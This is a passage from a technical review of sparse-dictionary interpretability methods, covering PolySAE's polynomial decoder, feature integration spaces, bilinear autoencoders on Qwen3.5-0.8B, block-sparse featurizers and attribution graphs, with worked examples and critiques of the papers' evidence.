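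The term $C_1 h$ is an ordinary linear decoder. If $u_i$ is the row of $U$ for latent $i$, written as a column, then the latent's atom is $C_1 u_i$. The quadratic term produces the products, because each entry of $h$ is a weighted sum of latent values. With two latents and weights $a$ and $b$, squaring one entry gives

$$(a z_1 + b z_2)^2 = a^2 z_1^2 + 2ab\, z_1 z_2 + b^2 z_2^2 .$$

The cubic term produces products of three latents in the same way. Training sets the values of $\lambda_2$ and $\lambda_3$. If both are zero, the decoder is a standard SAE decoder.

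Suppose the three entries of an activation stand for "famous", "beverage" and "brand". The star latent has the atom $(1, 0, 0)$ and the value 1, and the coffee latent has the atom $(0, 1, 0)$ and the value 2. Their weighted sum is $(1, 2, 0)$, and the third entry is zero whatever values the two latents take. Now let $U$ have the columns $(1, 1)/\sqrt2$ and $(1, -1)/\sqrt2$, so that the squared entries of $h$ are $4.5$ and $0.5$. If $C_2$ multiplies the first by $(0, 0, 0.25)$ and the second by $(0, 0, -0.25)$, and $\lambda_2 = 1$, the quadratic term adds $(0, 0, 1)$ and the reconstruction becomes $(1, 2, 1)$. When only one of the two latents is active, the two squares are equal, so their contributions cancel and the third entry stays zero.

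The squares cancel here because of the chosen weights, but nothing in PolySAE's training forces them to cancel. A latent that is active alone can contribute $z_i^2$ and $z_i^3$ terms, so its contribution to the output can follow a curve as its value grows. This makes PolySAE partly an additive curved decoder. Testing a version with squares and cubes of single latents but no products of different latents would show how much of any benefit comes from this curvature.

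The columns of $U$ have length one and are perpendicular to each other, as in the example. Gradient steps disturb this arrangement, so training restores it after each step with a QR decomposition, a standard way to make a set of columns perpendicular. Koromilas and colleagues impose the constraint so that the decoder doesn't use several columns for nearly the same combination of latents.

### The cost of sharing directions between pairs

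A dictionary of 16,384 latents has 134,209,536 pairs, and giving each pair its own vector of 768 entries would take 103 billion numbers. PolySAE avoids this by setting $R_2 = R_3 = 64$ for GPT-2 Small, so $C_2$ and $C_3$ together contain only 98,304 numbers. The square matrix $C_1$ has another 589,824. With the two $\lambda$s, PolySAE adds 688,130 parameters, or 2.7% of the standard SAE's 25.2 million. Most of the added parameters are in $C_1$, which is used with $U$ to specify the atoms, not the interactions. The share is larger for wider activations, at about 8% for Gemma 2 2B. On GPT-2, ranks above 64 did not improve reconstruction.

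Every pair's contribution is restricted to a mixture of the same 64 columns of $C_2$, with weights set by the entries of $u_i$ and $u_j$. So the decoder can't adjust its correction for star and coffee without also changing the corrections for other pairs that involve either latent.

Because $C_1$ is square, one can normally invert it and recover $h$ from the linear part of the reconstruction, $C_1 h$. The quadratic and cubic terms are therefore functions of that linear part alone. If other active latents added up to the same vector as star and coffee, the decoder would add the same correction, even though neither star nor coffee was active. PolySAE is thus equivalent to a linear decoder followed by a fixed, smooth distortion of activation space. One can interpret this distortion as "binding" between particular latents, but the formula does not require that interpretation.

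### Better probing with similar reconstruction

Koromilas and colleagues compared PolySAE with standard SAEs on GPT-2 Small, Pythia-410M, Pythia-1.4B and Gemma 2 2B. They used three sparsifiers: top-k, BatchTopK (which limits active latents across a whole batch, so the number can vary between activations) and Matryoshka (which trains nested dictionaries of several sizes). All dictionaries had 16,384 latents and $k = 64$.

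Their main measure was single-latent probing on six text classification datasets from SAEBench. For each class, they picked the latent whose average value differed most between texts inside and outside the class, and trained a classifier on that latent alone. Scores are F1, as percentages. The table shows PolySAE's lead, averaged across the three sparsifiers. The last column combines these results with the reported gains from using five latents per class instead of one.

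| Model | PolySAE's lead with one latent (points) | Lead with five latents (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 11.7 | 4.1 |
| Pythia-410M | 9.5 | 9.0 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 8.5 | 8.7 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 3.3 | 0.3 |
| Average | 8.3 | 5.5 |

With one latent, PolySAE had the higher mean F1 in all 12 combinations of model and sparsifier, but its lead was smallest on the largest model. With top-k on Gemma, PolySAE led by 0.7 points with one latent, but the standard SAE led by 7 points with five. Koromilas and colleagues interpret PolySAE's usually smaller gains from extra latents as a sign that it concentrates each concept in fewer latents. Such concentration is useful to someone who wants one latent per concept, but it also means that a standard SAE often has much of the same information spread over several latents.

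PolySAE did not improve reconstruction overall. Its mean squared error was higher than the standard SAE's in seven of the 12 combinations, equal to two decimal places in two, and lower in three, all of them Matryoshka dictionaries. With top-k on GPT-2, the error rose from 0.52 to 0.55. The cross-entropy recovered stayed within 0.003 of the standard SAE's in every case. Any benefit is therefore in the latents, which is surprising for a change to the decoder. Koromilas and colleagues suggest that the products absorb variation due to context, making the encoder less likely to split a concept into several context-specific latents.

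Their ablation on GPT-2 only partly tests this explanation. A polynomial decoder with full ranks and no perpendicularity constraint scored 76.0. Reducing the ranks lowered the score to 75.0, and making the columns of $U$ perpendicular raised it to 77.9. The standard SAE scored 67.1, so a large difference remains without the constraint. But every polynomial version also builds its atoms from shared projections, which can change how gradient descent trains them. Training the same decoder with $\lambda_2$ and $\lambda_3$ fixed at zero would separate this effect from the effect of the products.

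The linear baselines also vary a lot. On Pythia-1.4B, a standard top-k SAE scored 75.9 and a standard BatchTopK SAE scored 64.6, a difference about as large as PolySAE's typical gain. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proposes another useful control for probing scores, an SAE whose atoms stay frozen at random values. Freezing only PolySAE's interaction weights at random values would show whether the latents improve because of what those weights learn.

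PolySAE also produced Wasserstein distances 2 to 10 times as large between the latent values for texts inside and outside a class. This distance measures how far the values in one distribution would have to move to match the other. Doubling all the latent values doubles the distance, even though the two distributions overlap as much as before. A larger distance is therefore good evidence of better separation only if the latents of both dictionaries have the same scale.

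### What the interaction weights show

To test what the products represent, Koromilas and colleagues defined the strength of a pair of latents as $\lambda_2$ times the length of $C_2(u_i * u_j)$, where $*$ multiplies the first 64 entries of the two rows elementwise. They counted how often both latents were active at the same token in a million web texts. The correlation between strength and co-occurrence was 0.06. For a standard SAE, they measured strength as the covariance of the two latents' values, and its correlation with co-occurrence was 0.82. They conclude that the products capture composition that is largely independent of frequency.

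The two correlations are not comparable. Covariance is computed from data, and the product of two latent values is nonzero only when both are active, so covariance is almost guaranteed to correlate strongly with co-occurrence. PolySAE's interaction strength depends only on the weights, and random weights would also give a correlation near zero. A fairer comparison would use the covariance of PolySAE's own latents, or a quantity for the standard SAE that also depends only on weights, such as the overlap between atoms.

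Some of the strongest pairs of latents rarely occur together, and Koromilas and colleagues treat these as especially interesting. But if two latents are never active together during training, their product is always zero and has no direct effect on what the decoder learns. Because all pairs share the same 64 directions, the product's weight is then a by-product of how each latent interacts with others.

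Individual examples are more persuasive. A latent for the suffix "-ers" and one for "administration" are both active on "Administrators", and latents for "secret" and "WikiLeaks" are both active on "WikiSecrets". In a cubic example, latents for "-ing", the stock market and investing are all active on "Investing.com". To see how common such pairs are, Koromilas and colleagues took the 10,000 latents with the largest total activation, which form about 50 million pairs. Of these pairs, 292,361 had a non-negligible strength. GPT-4o-mini scored 70,000 of those from 0 to 1, and 8,550 (12%) scored above 0.9.

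That leaves 61,450 scored pairs at or below 0.9. Some may be partly interpretable, while others may correct reconstruction errors that have no simple description. Another 222,361 pairs have no score. A reconstruction with 64 active latents also involves 2,016 active pairs and 41,664 active triples, so someone explaining a single activation would need to know which of them matter.

The high scores are ambiguous too. Koromilas and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini the words that most activate each latent and sentences in which both latents were active, then had it rate how well each sentence matched the concept implied by the two together. Two latents for surgery and transgender topics would probably get a high rating on a sentence about gender reassignment surgery even if their product had no effect on the reconstruction. The paper reports no scores for weakly interacting pairs that occur together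 equally often, which would show how much of the 12% to expect from co-occurrence alone. GPT-4o-mini was also not given the vector that the product adds, so the test does not show that the star and coffee product points towards "brand". The steering test does not examine that vector either, because it adds only the two linear atoms.

A product term also needs its constituent latents to be active in the compound. If "star" switches off inside "Starbucks", the product of star and coffee is zero. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak, 2026) tested whether latents stay active in ordinary linear SAEs by adding compatible adjectives to nouns, as in "yellow shovel". Typically, 20 to 60% of the latents originally active on the noun switched off. PolySAE's training could encourage constituents to stay active, and the published examples come from tokens where they did, but those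 examples don't show how often this happens.

### Feature identity and feature integration

Claflin (2026), in *Feature Integration Spaces*, similarly proposes that activations encode both *feature identity* (which concepts are present) and *feature integration* (how they combine). For example, "surprise" together with "birthday" suggests joy, while "surprise" together with "diagnosis" suggests anxiety.

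The model adds three outputs: the reconstruction from a top-k SAE, a linear integration term and a nonlinear integration term. The linear term is another weighted sum of latents. The nonlinear term gives each latent a learned vector $v_i$ with 300 entries and computes

$$\frac12\left[\Big(\sum_i z_i v_i\Big)^2 - \sum_i (z_i v_i)^2\right] = \sum_{i<j} z_i z_j\,(v_i * v_j),$$

with squares taken entry by entry. Subtracting the second sum removes the squares of single latents, which PolySAE keeps. A small ReLU network then turns the 300 numbers into a contribution to the reconstruction, so the final output can depend on more than two latents at once.

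Claflin trained the model on layer 16 of OpenLLaMA-3B with 50,000 latents, 1,024 of them active, on 5 million tokens of Wikipedia text. In an early version, Claflin trained the SAE first and then trained the integration terms to predict its error, which lowered the total error by 23%. Training all three parts together did better. The error was 0.162, compared with 0.275 for the SAE alone, a reported improvement of 41.3%.

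Claflin also replaced the original activations with the reconstructions and measured the change in OpenLLaMA-3B's predictions using KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of predicted probabilities are identical. The linear term alone reduced the KL divergence by 50.9%, the nonlinear term alone by 8.6%, and both together by 51.9%. Adding the nonlinear term to the linear one therefore improves the reduction by just one percentage point, though Claflin stresses that the nonlinear term alone achieves about a sixth of the total reduction with only 3% of the parameters. The corresponding reductions in the increase in the model's loss were 25.7%, 4.2% and 26.2%, respectively.

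The success of the linear term is puzzling. If it receives the same latent values as the SAE's decoder, one can add its vectors to the atoms and get an ordinary linear decoder, so the improvement must come from differences in training or in how the baseline ties its weights. If it also receives latents that the SAE's decoder ignores, the comparison involves different levels of sparsity. In either case, the 41.3% does not measure what products contribute. In both Claflin's results and PolySAE's, products of latents do little to improve a linear decoder's reconstruction.

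Claflin reports that joint training produced two groups of latents, one with small squared norms and one with large, and that the small-norm group contributed more to integration. The correlation between squared norm and share of integration was $-0.987$. However, the calculation divides each latent's weight between direct reconstruction and integration. A latent with a small atom has little direct weight, so a larger share of its weight goes to integration almost automatically.

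To interpret the nonlinear term, Claflin trained a second SAE, with 7,500 latents, on the term's 300 numbers. One latent responded strongly to differences in formality and emotion between texts. Changing its value affected the model's predictions of words such as "devastated" and "basically", and the effect depended on the combination of formality and emotion ($p = 0.027$). This is weak evidence, because Claflin chose the latent from thousands using the same two properties. The passages that activated the second SAE's latents most strongly were also uninformative, often showing only "that" or a closing bracket.

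Latents can interact in their effects on the model's behaviour even if the decoder contains no products. Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, studied linear SAEs for three language models. For each prompt, they removed different subsets of the 16 most active latents and measured the model's response, then tried to predict the ranking of held-out subsets. Adding up the effects of individual latents gave an average rank correlation of 0.978, and including pairs raised it to 0.996. Since the decoder was linear, those pairwise effects arose in the later layers. Products in the decoder are appropriate only for combinations that the activation already contains.

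### One latent for each compound

The main objection to PolySAE is that a linear dictionary can give each compound its own latent. A latent for "Starbucks" would have whatever atom best fits the activation, and one active latent would replace two. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) explains why training favours this. With three colours and three shapes, a small dictionary might have six latents and use two to reconstruct a blue square, while a larger one can have nine latents, one per combination, and use only one. *Tree SAE* (2026) makes the same point with a "red triangle" latent, which leaves the reconstruction error unchanged and lowers L0.

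Koromilas and colleagues accept that a large enough SAE can hold word parts, words and phrases side by side, and that this works well for reconstruction and intervention. But they object that listing them separately hides how the concepts relate to each other. A "Starbucks" latent doesn't show that the word combines "star" and "coffee", and separate latents for "administration" and "administrators" don't show what the suffix does. They also argue that if the dictionary has only the constituents, a linear decoder can't distinguish the compound from two words that happen to occur together.

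A linear decoder could also keep "star" and "coffee" active and add a third latent for companies, which other brands could share. In the Starbucks sentence from the paper, the standard SAE had an active latent associated with Apple and Google. Such a latent supplies the "brand" part of the composed meaning, and any of the other 63 active latents could supply more, though Koromilas and colleagues present this as a failure to capture that meaning.

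Researchers can also break down compound latents after training. Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the atoms of a GPT-2 dictionary with 49,152 latents. It reconstructed each atom from about four of 2,304 smaller parts. The "Einstein" atom became a sum of parts for scientists, famous people, Germany and a few others. Given descriptions of a latent's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time. This answers much of the complaint that compound latents hide their constituents, and the decoder stays linear. However, the parts explained only 55% of the variance in the atoms. The rest could include the non-additive meaning that PolySAE is designed to capture, or details too specific for so few parts to represent. Levinson's *MetaSAEs* (2026) applies the idea during training by penalizing latents that break down easily, which makes the latents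 more atomic.

Products have an advantage when many compounds share a pattern. Separate latents for 8,550 compounds would add about 13 million parameters to the GPT-2 dictionary, an increase of 52%. PolySAE adds 688,130 parameters, enough for only about 448 more latents. This saving matters much more for something like a suffix that changes hundreds of stems in related ways than for "Starbucks", where one latent adds few parameters and the relation between "star" and "coffee" has little bearing on other words. The experiments do not settle the comparison, because they use at most 16,384 latents and the objection concerns wider linear dictionaries.

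A more direct test would compute the earlier difference for pairs of concepts, $x_{AB} - x_A - x_B + x_0$, on compounds left out of training. It would then check whether the product term for the same two latents points in the same direction as this difference and grows with it.

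## Reading and reconstructing with quadratic latents

A bilinear autoencoder multiplies entries of the activation $x$, so each latent is a quadratic function of $x$, whereas PolySAE multiplies latent values in the decoder. Dooms and Gauderis (2025) trained such bilinear dictionaries on small language models in *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders*, and with Wiggins and Oramas they extended the design in *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*. One quadratic latent can respond to every point on a circle, which a linear SAE may spread over many atoms. However, the dictionary reconstructs the matrix of all products of two entries of $x$ rather than $x$ itself, and this matrix determines $x$ only up to sign.

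### The lifted space

Each latent has a symmetric matrix $W_i$, and its value is

$$z_i = x^\top W_i\, x = \sum_{a,b} (W_i)_{ab}\, x_a x_b .$$

Doubling $x$ quadruples $z_i$, so the latent is not linear in $x$. Now let $X = xx^\top$, the matrix whose entry in row $a$ and column $b$ is $x_a x_b$. The latent's value is a weighted sum of the entries of $X$ with fixed weights, so it is linear in $X$. The space of these matrices is the lifted space. The decoder uses the same matrices as the encoder:

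$$\hat X = \sum_i z_i W_i .$$

This is a linear dictionary whose atoms are matrices. The reconstruction is still a sum with one term per latent, but it approximates $X$ rather than $x$.

If $x = (3, 4)$, then $X$ has 9 and 16 on its diagonal and 12 in both off-diagonal positions. Suppose $W_1$ has a single 1 in its top left corner, $W_2$ has a single 1 in its bottom right corner, and all their other entries are zero. Then $z_1 = 9$, $z_2 = 16$, and $\hat X$ gets the diagonal right but has zeros where the 12s should be. Reconstructing the 12s requires a third latent whose matrix has nonzero entries off the diagonal.

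The encoder has no sparsifying step, so latents are rarely exactly zero. Training encourages sparsity with a penalty on each latent's values over a batch of $n$ tokens. If $v$ is the list of those values minus a learned offset, the penalty is the Hoyer density

$$\frac{\|v\|_1 / \|v\|_2 - 1}{\sqrt n - 1},$$

which is 0 when only one entry of $v$ is nonzero and 1 when all entries are equally large. A latent with the same value on 1% of 8,192 tokens and zero on the rest scores about 0.09 with no offset. Multiplying all the values by a constant leaves the density unchanged, so training cannot lower the penalty by shrinking them, as it can with an L1 penalty. Dooms and Gauderis found that they could lower the average density from 0.6 to 0.2 without hurting reconstruction.

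### Computing the loss without the large matrix

For Qwen3.5-0.8B, the main model in the 2026 paper, $x$ has 1,024 entries and $X$ has more than a million. Building $\hat X$ for every token would be far too slow. But the squared error expands into three terms that never require it:

$$\|\hat X - X\|^2 = z^\top K z - 2\|z\|^2 + \|x\|^4 .$$

Here $K_{ij}$ is the dot product of $W_i$ and $W_j$, flattened into vectors. The middle term is simple because the dot product of $\hat X$ with $X$ is $\sum_i z_i \cdot z_i$. In the example, $K$ is the identity matrix, and the formula gives $337 - 674 + 625 = 288$. This equals $12^2 + 12^2$, the error from the two missing entries.

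Storing 8,192 separate matrices of this size would take 8.6 billion numbers. The autoencoder therefore builds them from 16,384 shared units. Unit $j$ has two vectors, $l_j$ and $r_j$, and computes $(l_j \cdot x)(r_j \cdot x)$. Latent $i$ is a weighted sum of these products, with weights $C_{ij}$. If $L$ and $R$ contain the vectors as rows, then

$$K = C\,(LL^\top * RR^\top)\,C^\top ,$$

where $*$ multiplies entry by entry. Computing the loss takes time that grows with the square of the number of latents, but one can process $K$ in blocks to save memory. Training on about 8 million tokens takes around 15 minutes on one consumer graphics card.

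### One latent for a circle

The simplest quadratic latent has $W = ww^\top$ for some unit vector $w$. Its value is $(w \cdot x)^2$, the squared length of the activation's component along $w$. $W$ has rank one, so the latent depends on a single direction. Unlike a ReLU latent, which is active on only one side of a boundary, this latent is large when $x$ lies far along $w$ in either direction.

Dooms and colleagues argue that squared latents are also far more selective, but their comparison uses different cut-offs. For random activations $x$ of length one, $(w \cdot x)^2$ exceeds 0.5 much less often than $w \cdot x$ does, and the ratio of the two frequencies shrinks exponentially as the number of entries in $x$ grows. However, the square exceeds 0.5 only when the projection $w \cdot x$ is above 0.71 in size. With matching cut-offs of 0.25 for the square and 0.5 for the projection, the squared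 latent is active exactly twice as often as the linear one, because it also responds when $w \cdot x$ is below −0.5.

Adding two rank-one latents at right angles gives $z = x_1^2 + x_2^2$, the squared distance from the origin in a plane. Suppose the weekdays lie on the unit circle in that plane and other tokens lie near the origin. The combined latent is then 1 for every weekday and about 0 for other tokens. A sphere works the same way with three directions.

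The latent's value identifies the activation as a weekday without indicating which one. That limits what it can reconstruct. At angle $\theta$ on the circle, the part of $X$ that belongs to the plane is

$$\frac12\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix} + \frac{\cos 2\theta}{2}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&-1\end{pmatrix} + \frac{\sin 2\theta}{2}\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

The circle latent supplies only the first term, which leaves half of this part's squared size unexplained. Exact reconstruction requires two more latents. The 2026 paper describes a circle as needing one rank-two latent instead of two linear atoms. This is right for detecting the circle and finding its plane, but two linear atoms with signed values can also reconstruct each point.

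### Reading a latent's subspace from its weights

Any symmetric matrix has eigenvectors $v_j$ at right angles to one another, with eigenvalues $\lambda_j$, so the latent's value is

$$z = \sum_j \lambda_j\,(v_j \cdot x)^2 .$$

The eigenvectors are the directions that the latent depends on, and the eigenvalues measure how strongly it depends on each. One can compute both from the weights without running the model on any text. For example, take

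$$W = \begin{pmatrix}2&1&0\\1&2&0\\0&0&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

Its eigenvalues are 3 for the direction $(1,1,0)/\sqrt2$, 1 for $(1,-1,0)/\sqrt2$, and 0 for $(0,0,1)$. The latent therefore does not depend on the third entry of the activation, and its value is constant along ellipses in the plane of the first two entries. If one eigenvalue is positive and another negative, the curves of constant value are hyperbolas, and the latent contrasts the two directions. For instance, $x_1^2 - x_2^2$ is positive when the activation extends further along the first direction than the second.

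Sums of quadratic latents are just as easy to analyze, because adding two of them gives another quadratic latent with matrix $W_1 + W_2$. The sum of two ReLU latents is generally not a ReLU latent. Researchers can also compare quadratic latents across dictionaries using their matrices, without collecting statistics on when each is active.

The weights don't show how activations are arranged inside the subspace. A circle, a filled disc and seven separate clusters could all produce the same matrix. To see the arrangement, Dooms and colleagues project activations onto a latent's top three eigenvectors in an online viewer, which covers 8,192 latents from layer 18 of Qwen3.5-0.8B. The viewer draws from about 8 million tokens and oversamples those far from the origin, because a dense central cloud would otherwise hide the rest. The projection is linear, so it doesn't bend the data, but the sampling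 makes sparse outer structure look more common than it is.

### Atomic, composite and quadratic dictionaries

The mixing weights $C$ control how complicated a latent can become. Dooms and colleagues compare three settings:

- In an *atomic* dictionary, each latent uses one unit. In theory its matrix has rank one. In practice the unit's two vectors may differ, which allows rank two and negative values.
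- In a *composite* dictionary, only 0.1% of the entries of $C$ may be nonzero. That leaves about 16 units per latent on average, and training decides how to distribute them.
- In a *quadratic* dictionary, $C$ is unrestricted, and a latent can depend on every direction in the activation.

The composite setting is a compromise between atomic and unrestricted latents. An atomic latent is easy to read but can't represent a large family of shapes. An unrestricted latent can represent any quadratic function the shared units can produce, but its eigenvectors may span the whole space, so a three-dimensional plot shows little of it.

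The 2025 version had no composite latents. Dooms and Gauderis trained rank-one latents with an additional bottleneck, looked for groups that interacted strongly in it, and merged the ten strongest members of each group into one matrix. They inspected about 50 such matrices from Qwen3-0.6B, and roughly half had nonlinear structure, including an off-centre circle for the first digits of years. The composite setting groups latents during training instead.

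### Reconstruction error on Qwen 3.5

Across the even-numbered layers of Qwen3.5-0.8B, atomic dictionaries had the highest reconstruction error, followed by composite and then quadratic ones. Results on Gemma 3 1B and Llama 3.2 1B were similar, though the error was much higher on Llama, whose activations are twice as wide and whose lifted space is therefore four times as large.

Each setting includes the more restricted ones as special cases, so an optimizer that works well should produce this order on almost any data. The order is therefore weak evidence for Dooms and colleagues' interpretation that concepts occupy many more directions than their intrinsic dimension requires. In a more informative result from the 2025 paper, routing 16,384 rank-one latents through a bottleneck of 2,048 mixtures lowered the error in all but the first layers. A bottleneck normally makes reconstruction harder,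 so this suggests that some combinations of directions belong together.

Comparing these errors with a standard SAE's requires a correction, because the SAE reconstructs $x$. The researchers converted its output $\hat x$ into a reconstruction of the lifted target, $\hat x \hat x^\top$. If $x$ has length one and the SAE's squared error is $s$, the error in the lifted space is

$$\|xx^\top - \hat x \hat x^\top\|^2 = \tfrac12\left(1 - \|\hat x\|^2\right)^2 + s\left(1 + \|\hat x\|^2\right) - \tfrac12 s^2 .$$

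When $\hat x$ also has length about one and $s$ is small, this is roughly $2s$. For instance, an SAE error of 0.20 becomes 0.38. After the exact correction, the bilinear autoencoders had lower error than a top-k SAE with $k = 32$ in most layers and settings.

The correction puts both errors on the same scale, but the comparison still favours the bilinear design in two ways. The SAE was trained to minimize error in $x$, not in $X$. More importantly, the SAE used 32 latents per token, while the bilinear autoencoders could use small values of all 8,192. When Dooms and Gauderis tried a top-k rule in a bilinear autoencoder, they needed $k$ above 500 to get competitive reconstructions. The bilinear autoencoders' lower error is therefore not evidence that their dictionaries are better at equal sparsity.

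Neither paper measures how well the model predicts text from the reconstructions. This could be measured by converting $\hat X$ back into an activation. The largest eigenvalue of $\hat X$ and its eigenvector give the best approximation of the form $\hat x \hat x^\top$, and the original activation could determine the sign of $\hat x$. The cross-entropy recovered could then be compared with an ordinary SAE's.

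### How many dimensions the latents use

In layer 18 of Qwen3.5-0.8B, five dimensions capture most composite latents well. Much of the structure is one-dimensional, though a smaller number of latents use more directions. Latents in the quadratic dictionary are consistently high-rank, so low-dimensional latents appear only when training imposes them.

The viewer shows several arrangements. One latent responds to specific years, which lie along lines. Another responds to references to the USA and has a small cluster for each token in "U.S.". A third places uses of "drug" between coffee, smoking and alcohol. A latent for "in" is positive or negative depending on whether a time or a place follows.

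Dooms and colleagues conclude that multi-dimensional geometry is highly prevalent, but a latent's rank is weak evidence for this, because a high-rank latent can be a composite of unrelated one-dimensional features. They note that several non-orthogonal directions often share a latent. One of the first four latents in the 2025 dictionary responded to words like "world" and "global" on one side and "believe" and "think" on the other, and Dooms and Gauderis suspected that the two groups merely shared a subspace. Before treating a high-rank latent as a curved feature, one should run Engels and colleagues' irreducibility tests on the projected activations.

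### Stable subspaces and unstable latents

Because the whole autoencoder is one linear map from $X$ to $\hat X$, researchers can compare two trained autoencoders exactly from their weights. If $A$ and $A'$ are the two maps, the global similarity is

$$1 - \frac{\|A - A'\|^2}{\|A\|^2 + \|A'\|^2} .$$

To compare individual latents, they first find the best one-to-one matching between the two dictionaries. In the 2026 paper, autoencoders with similar sparsity had a global similarity above 90%, but individual latents agreed only 15 to 50%. Some of this disagreement may come from differences in the strength of the sparsity penalty between runs rather than from chance. When only the random seed changed, Dooms and Gauderis found a global similarity above 99% for rank-one latents.

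They also found 50 to 60% agreement between individual latents in runs with different penalties. This is better than it looks, because their measure gave only 65 to 80% when they compared an autoencoder with itself. The decoder is the transpose of the encoder, not its inverse, so overlap between latents lowers the score even for a perfect match.

The earlier example with $x = (3, 4)$ shows how two dictionaries can agree globally but not individually. Its latents were $x_1^2$ and $x_2^2$. Another dictionary could have

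$$\frac{x_1^2 + x_2^2}{\sqrt2} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{x_1^2 - x_2^2}{\sqrt2} .$$

Its values are $25/\sqrt2$ and $-7/\sqrt2$, and it produces the same $\hat X$, with 9 and 16 on the diagonal. One dictionary appears to contain two separate directions, while the other appears to contain a circle and a contrast. Both have the same reconstruction error, so the choice between them depends entirely on the sparsity penalty and the restrictions on $C$.

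Dooms and Gauderis argue that the consistency of the whole matters more than that of single latents, since any mixture of quadratic latents can be analyzed in the same way. This is a good reason to compare whole subspaces, but it does not help someone who wants to interpret one latent as a concept. The high global similarity is also less surprising given that a linear autoencoder with tied weights and no sparsity penalty learns the subspace that holds the most variance, which the data determine. A stable subspace in $X$ could therefore reflect the overall statistics of the activations without identifying any concepts.

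Block-sparse dictionaries also use small subspaces as units. Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026), in *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, trained ten of them from different seeds on artificial sums of 128 known features, half of them curved. The best-matching block recovered 77% of a feature's variance on average. In an SAE of equal size, a single latent recovered 36%, and grouping latents raised this to as much as 65%. Blocks from different seeds mostly matched, but some features were represented by one block in one run and two in another. Using subspaces as units doesn't guarantee the same decomposition across seeds, even when the data fit the design.

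### What the lost sign removes

Since $(-x)(-x)^\top = xx^\top$, every quadratic latent has the same value for $x$ and $-x$. Dooms and colleagues consider this an advantage when a model uses both directions along a line for one concept, because a standard SAE needs two latents there. But opposite directions can represent different features. In the earlier example from Shi and colleagues, one feature sets a shared number $h$ to 1 and the other sets it to $-1$, so $h^2$ is 1 either way.

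A circle can lose information in the same way. If the months are evenly spaced around a circle centred on the origin, January and July are opposite each other, and every quadratic latent confined to that plane has the same value for both. The full matrix $X$ may still differ between the two months. If a third entry of the activation is 1 for both, its product with the first entry is 1 for January at $(1, 0, 1)$ and $-1$ for July at $(-1, 0, 1)$. A latent that separates the months has to include that product, so it can't depend on the plane alone. Projecting the activation onto the eigenvectors also restores the signs, so the viewer can show opposite points separately.

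The loss also affects readouts. The reconstruction estimates the square of a linear readout $r \cdot x$ as $r^\top \hat X r$, which is a sum over latents. Readouts of $+2$ and $-2$ both have the square 4, but a ReLU neuron in the next layer responds very differently to them.

### The missing causal tests

Neither paper changes a model's activations to see whether the latents affect its behaviour. Both leave this to future work, and Dooms and Gauderis write on the project page for *Bilinear Autoencoders* that these are "early days". There appears to be no later causal test of bilinear latents. A simple one would remove an activation's component in the span of a latent's top eigenvectors and compare the effect with that of removing its components in other subspaces of the same dimension and similar variance. This would test the subspace, but not the particular quadratic function the latent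 computes in it.

Researchers have run causal tests on block-sparse dictionaries. Fel and colleagues steered image generation in the diffusion model SDXL by moving along the manifolds they had found. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) reports that steering with such features changed which object a robot model targeted and how it behaved afterwards. Jerpelea and Ananthram found that removing and inserting blocks in image models affected the corresponding features, but most features were split among several blocks, so they had to remove quite a few at once to see the effect.

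These results make it more plausible that small subspaces are useful units, but they don't validate bilinear latents. A block-sparse dictionary keeps the signed position inside each block and reconstructs $x$ with a linear decoder, so removing a block specifies an exact change to the activation. With bilinear latents, removing $z_i W_i$ from $\hat X$ leaves a matrix that usually isn't the outer product of any activation with itself, so turning it into an edit requires choosing a further rule.

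## Attributing outputs to latents through a nonlinear decoder

Attribution divides an output of the model among the latents that contributed to it. When the decoder and readout are both linear, there is one obvious way to divide it. A nonlinear decoder allows several ways, which can give different results even for two latents.

### Contributions through a linear decoder

Let $r$ be a linear readout, such as the direction that raises one token's logit relative to another's. (A logit is the score that a language model converts into a token's probability.) With a linear decoder,

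$$r \cdot x = r \cdot b_d + \sum_i z_i\,(r \cdot d_i) + r \cdot (x - \hat{x}) .$$

Latent $i$ contributes $z_i\,(r \cdot d_i)$ to the readout, which is the sum of these contributions, the offset and the reconstruction error term. A large error term means the dictionary misses much of what the readout depends on.

The same formula connects latents in different layers, because each row of a standard encoder matrix is also a linear readout. The encoder computes the pre-activation of latent $t$, its value before the sparsifying step, as the dot product of the activation with row $e_t$, plus an offset. Each layer adds its output to a running vector, so the contribution of an earlier latent $s$ stays in the sum and adds $z_s\,(e_t \cdot d_s)$ to the pre-activation of latent $t$.

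Latents at earlier tokens can contribute through attention heads, which move information between positions. A head multiplies the earlier token's vector by a fixed matrix $M$ and by an attention weight $a$ that depends on the text, so the contribution is $z_s\,a\,(e_t \cdot M d_s)$. With $z_s = 2$, $a = 0.5$ and $e_t \cdot M d_s = 0.8$, the contribution is 0.8.

### Attribution graphs

These sums are exact only if nothing between the two latents is nonlinear. A transformer is nonlinear because attention weights depend on the activations, normalization divides each vector by its size, and the feedforward layers (MLPs) apply a nonlinear function to every neuron. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) hold attention patterns and normalization denominators at their values on the prompt. They replace the MLPs with transcoders, which are sparse dictionaries that read an MLP's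 input and predict its output. Their transcoders have linear decoders, and each latent can write to the outputs of several layers.

The result is an attribution graph, whose edge from latent $s$ to latent $t$ has the weight

$$A_{s \to t} = z_s\,(e_t \cdot J d_s) .$$

The matrix $J$ sums all the paths between the two latents through attention heads and direct connections, treating the frozen quantities as constants. If $s$ writes to several layers, the edge is the sum of the corresponding terms. Each latent's pre-activation is the sum of its incoming edges, including those from the prompt's tokens and the transcoders' reconstruction errors.

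Freezing attention hides why the model attended to a token. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt". The graph shows that the earlier "Sally" led the model to predict "Sally", but not that the model attended to that token because "Aunt" came before it.

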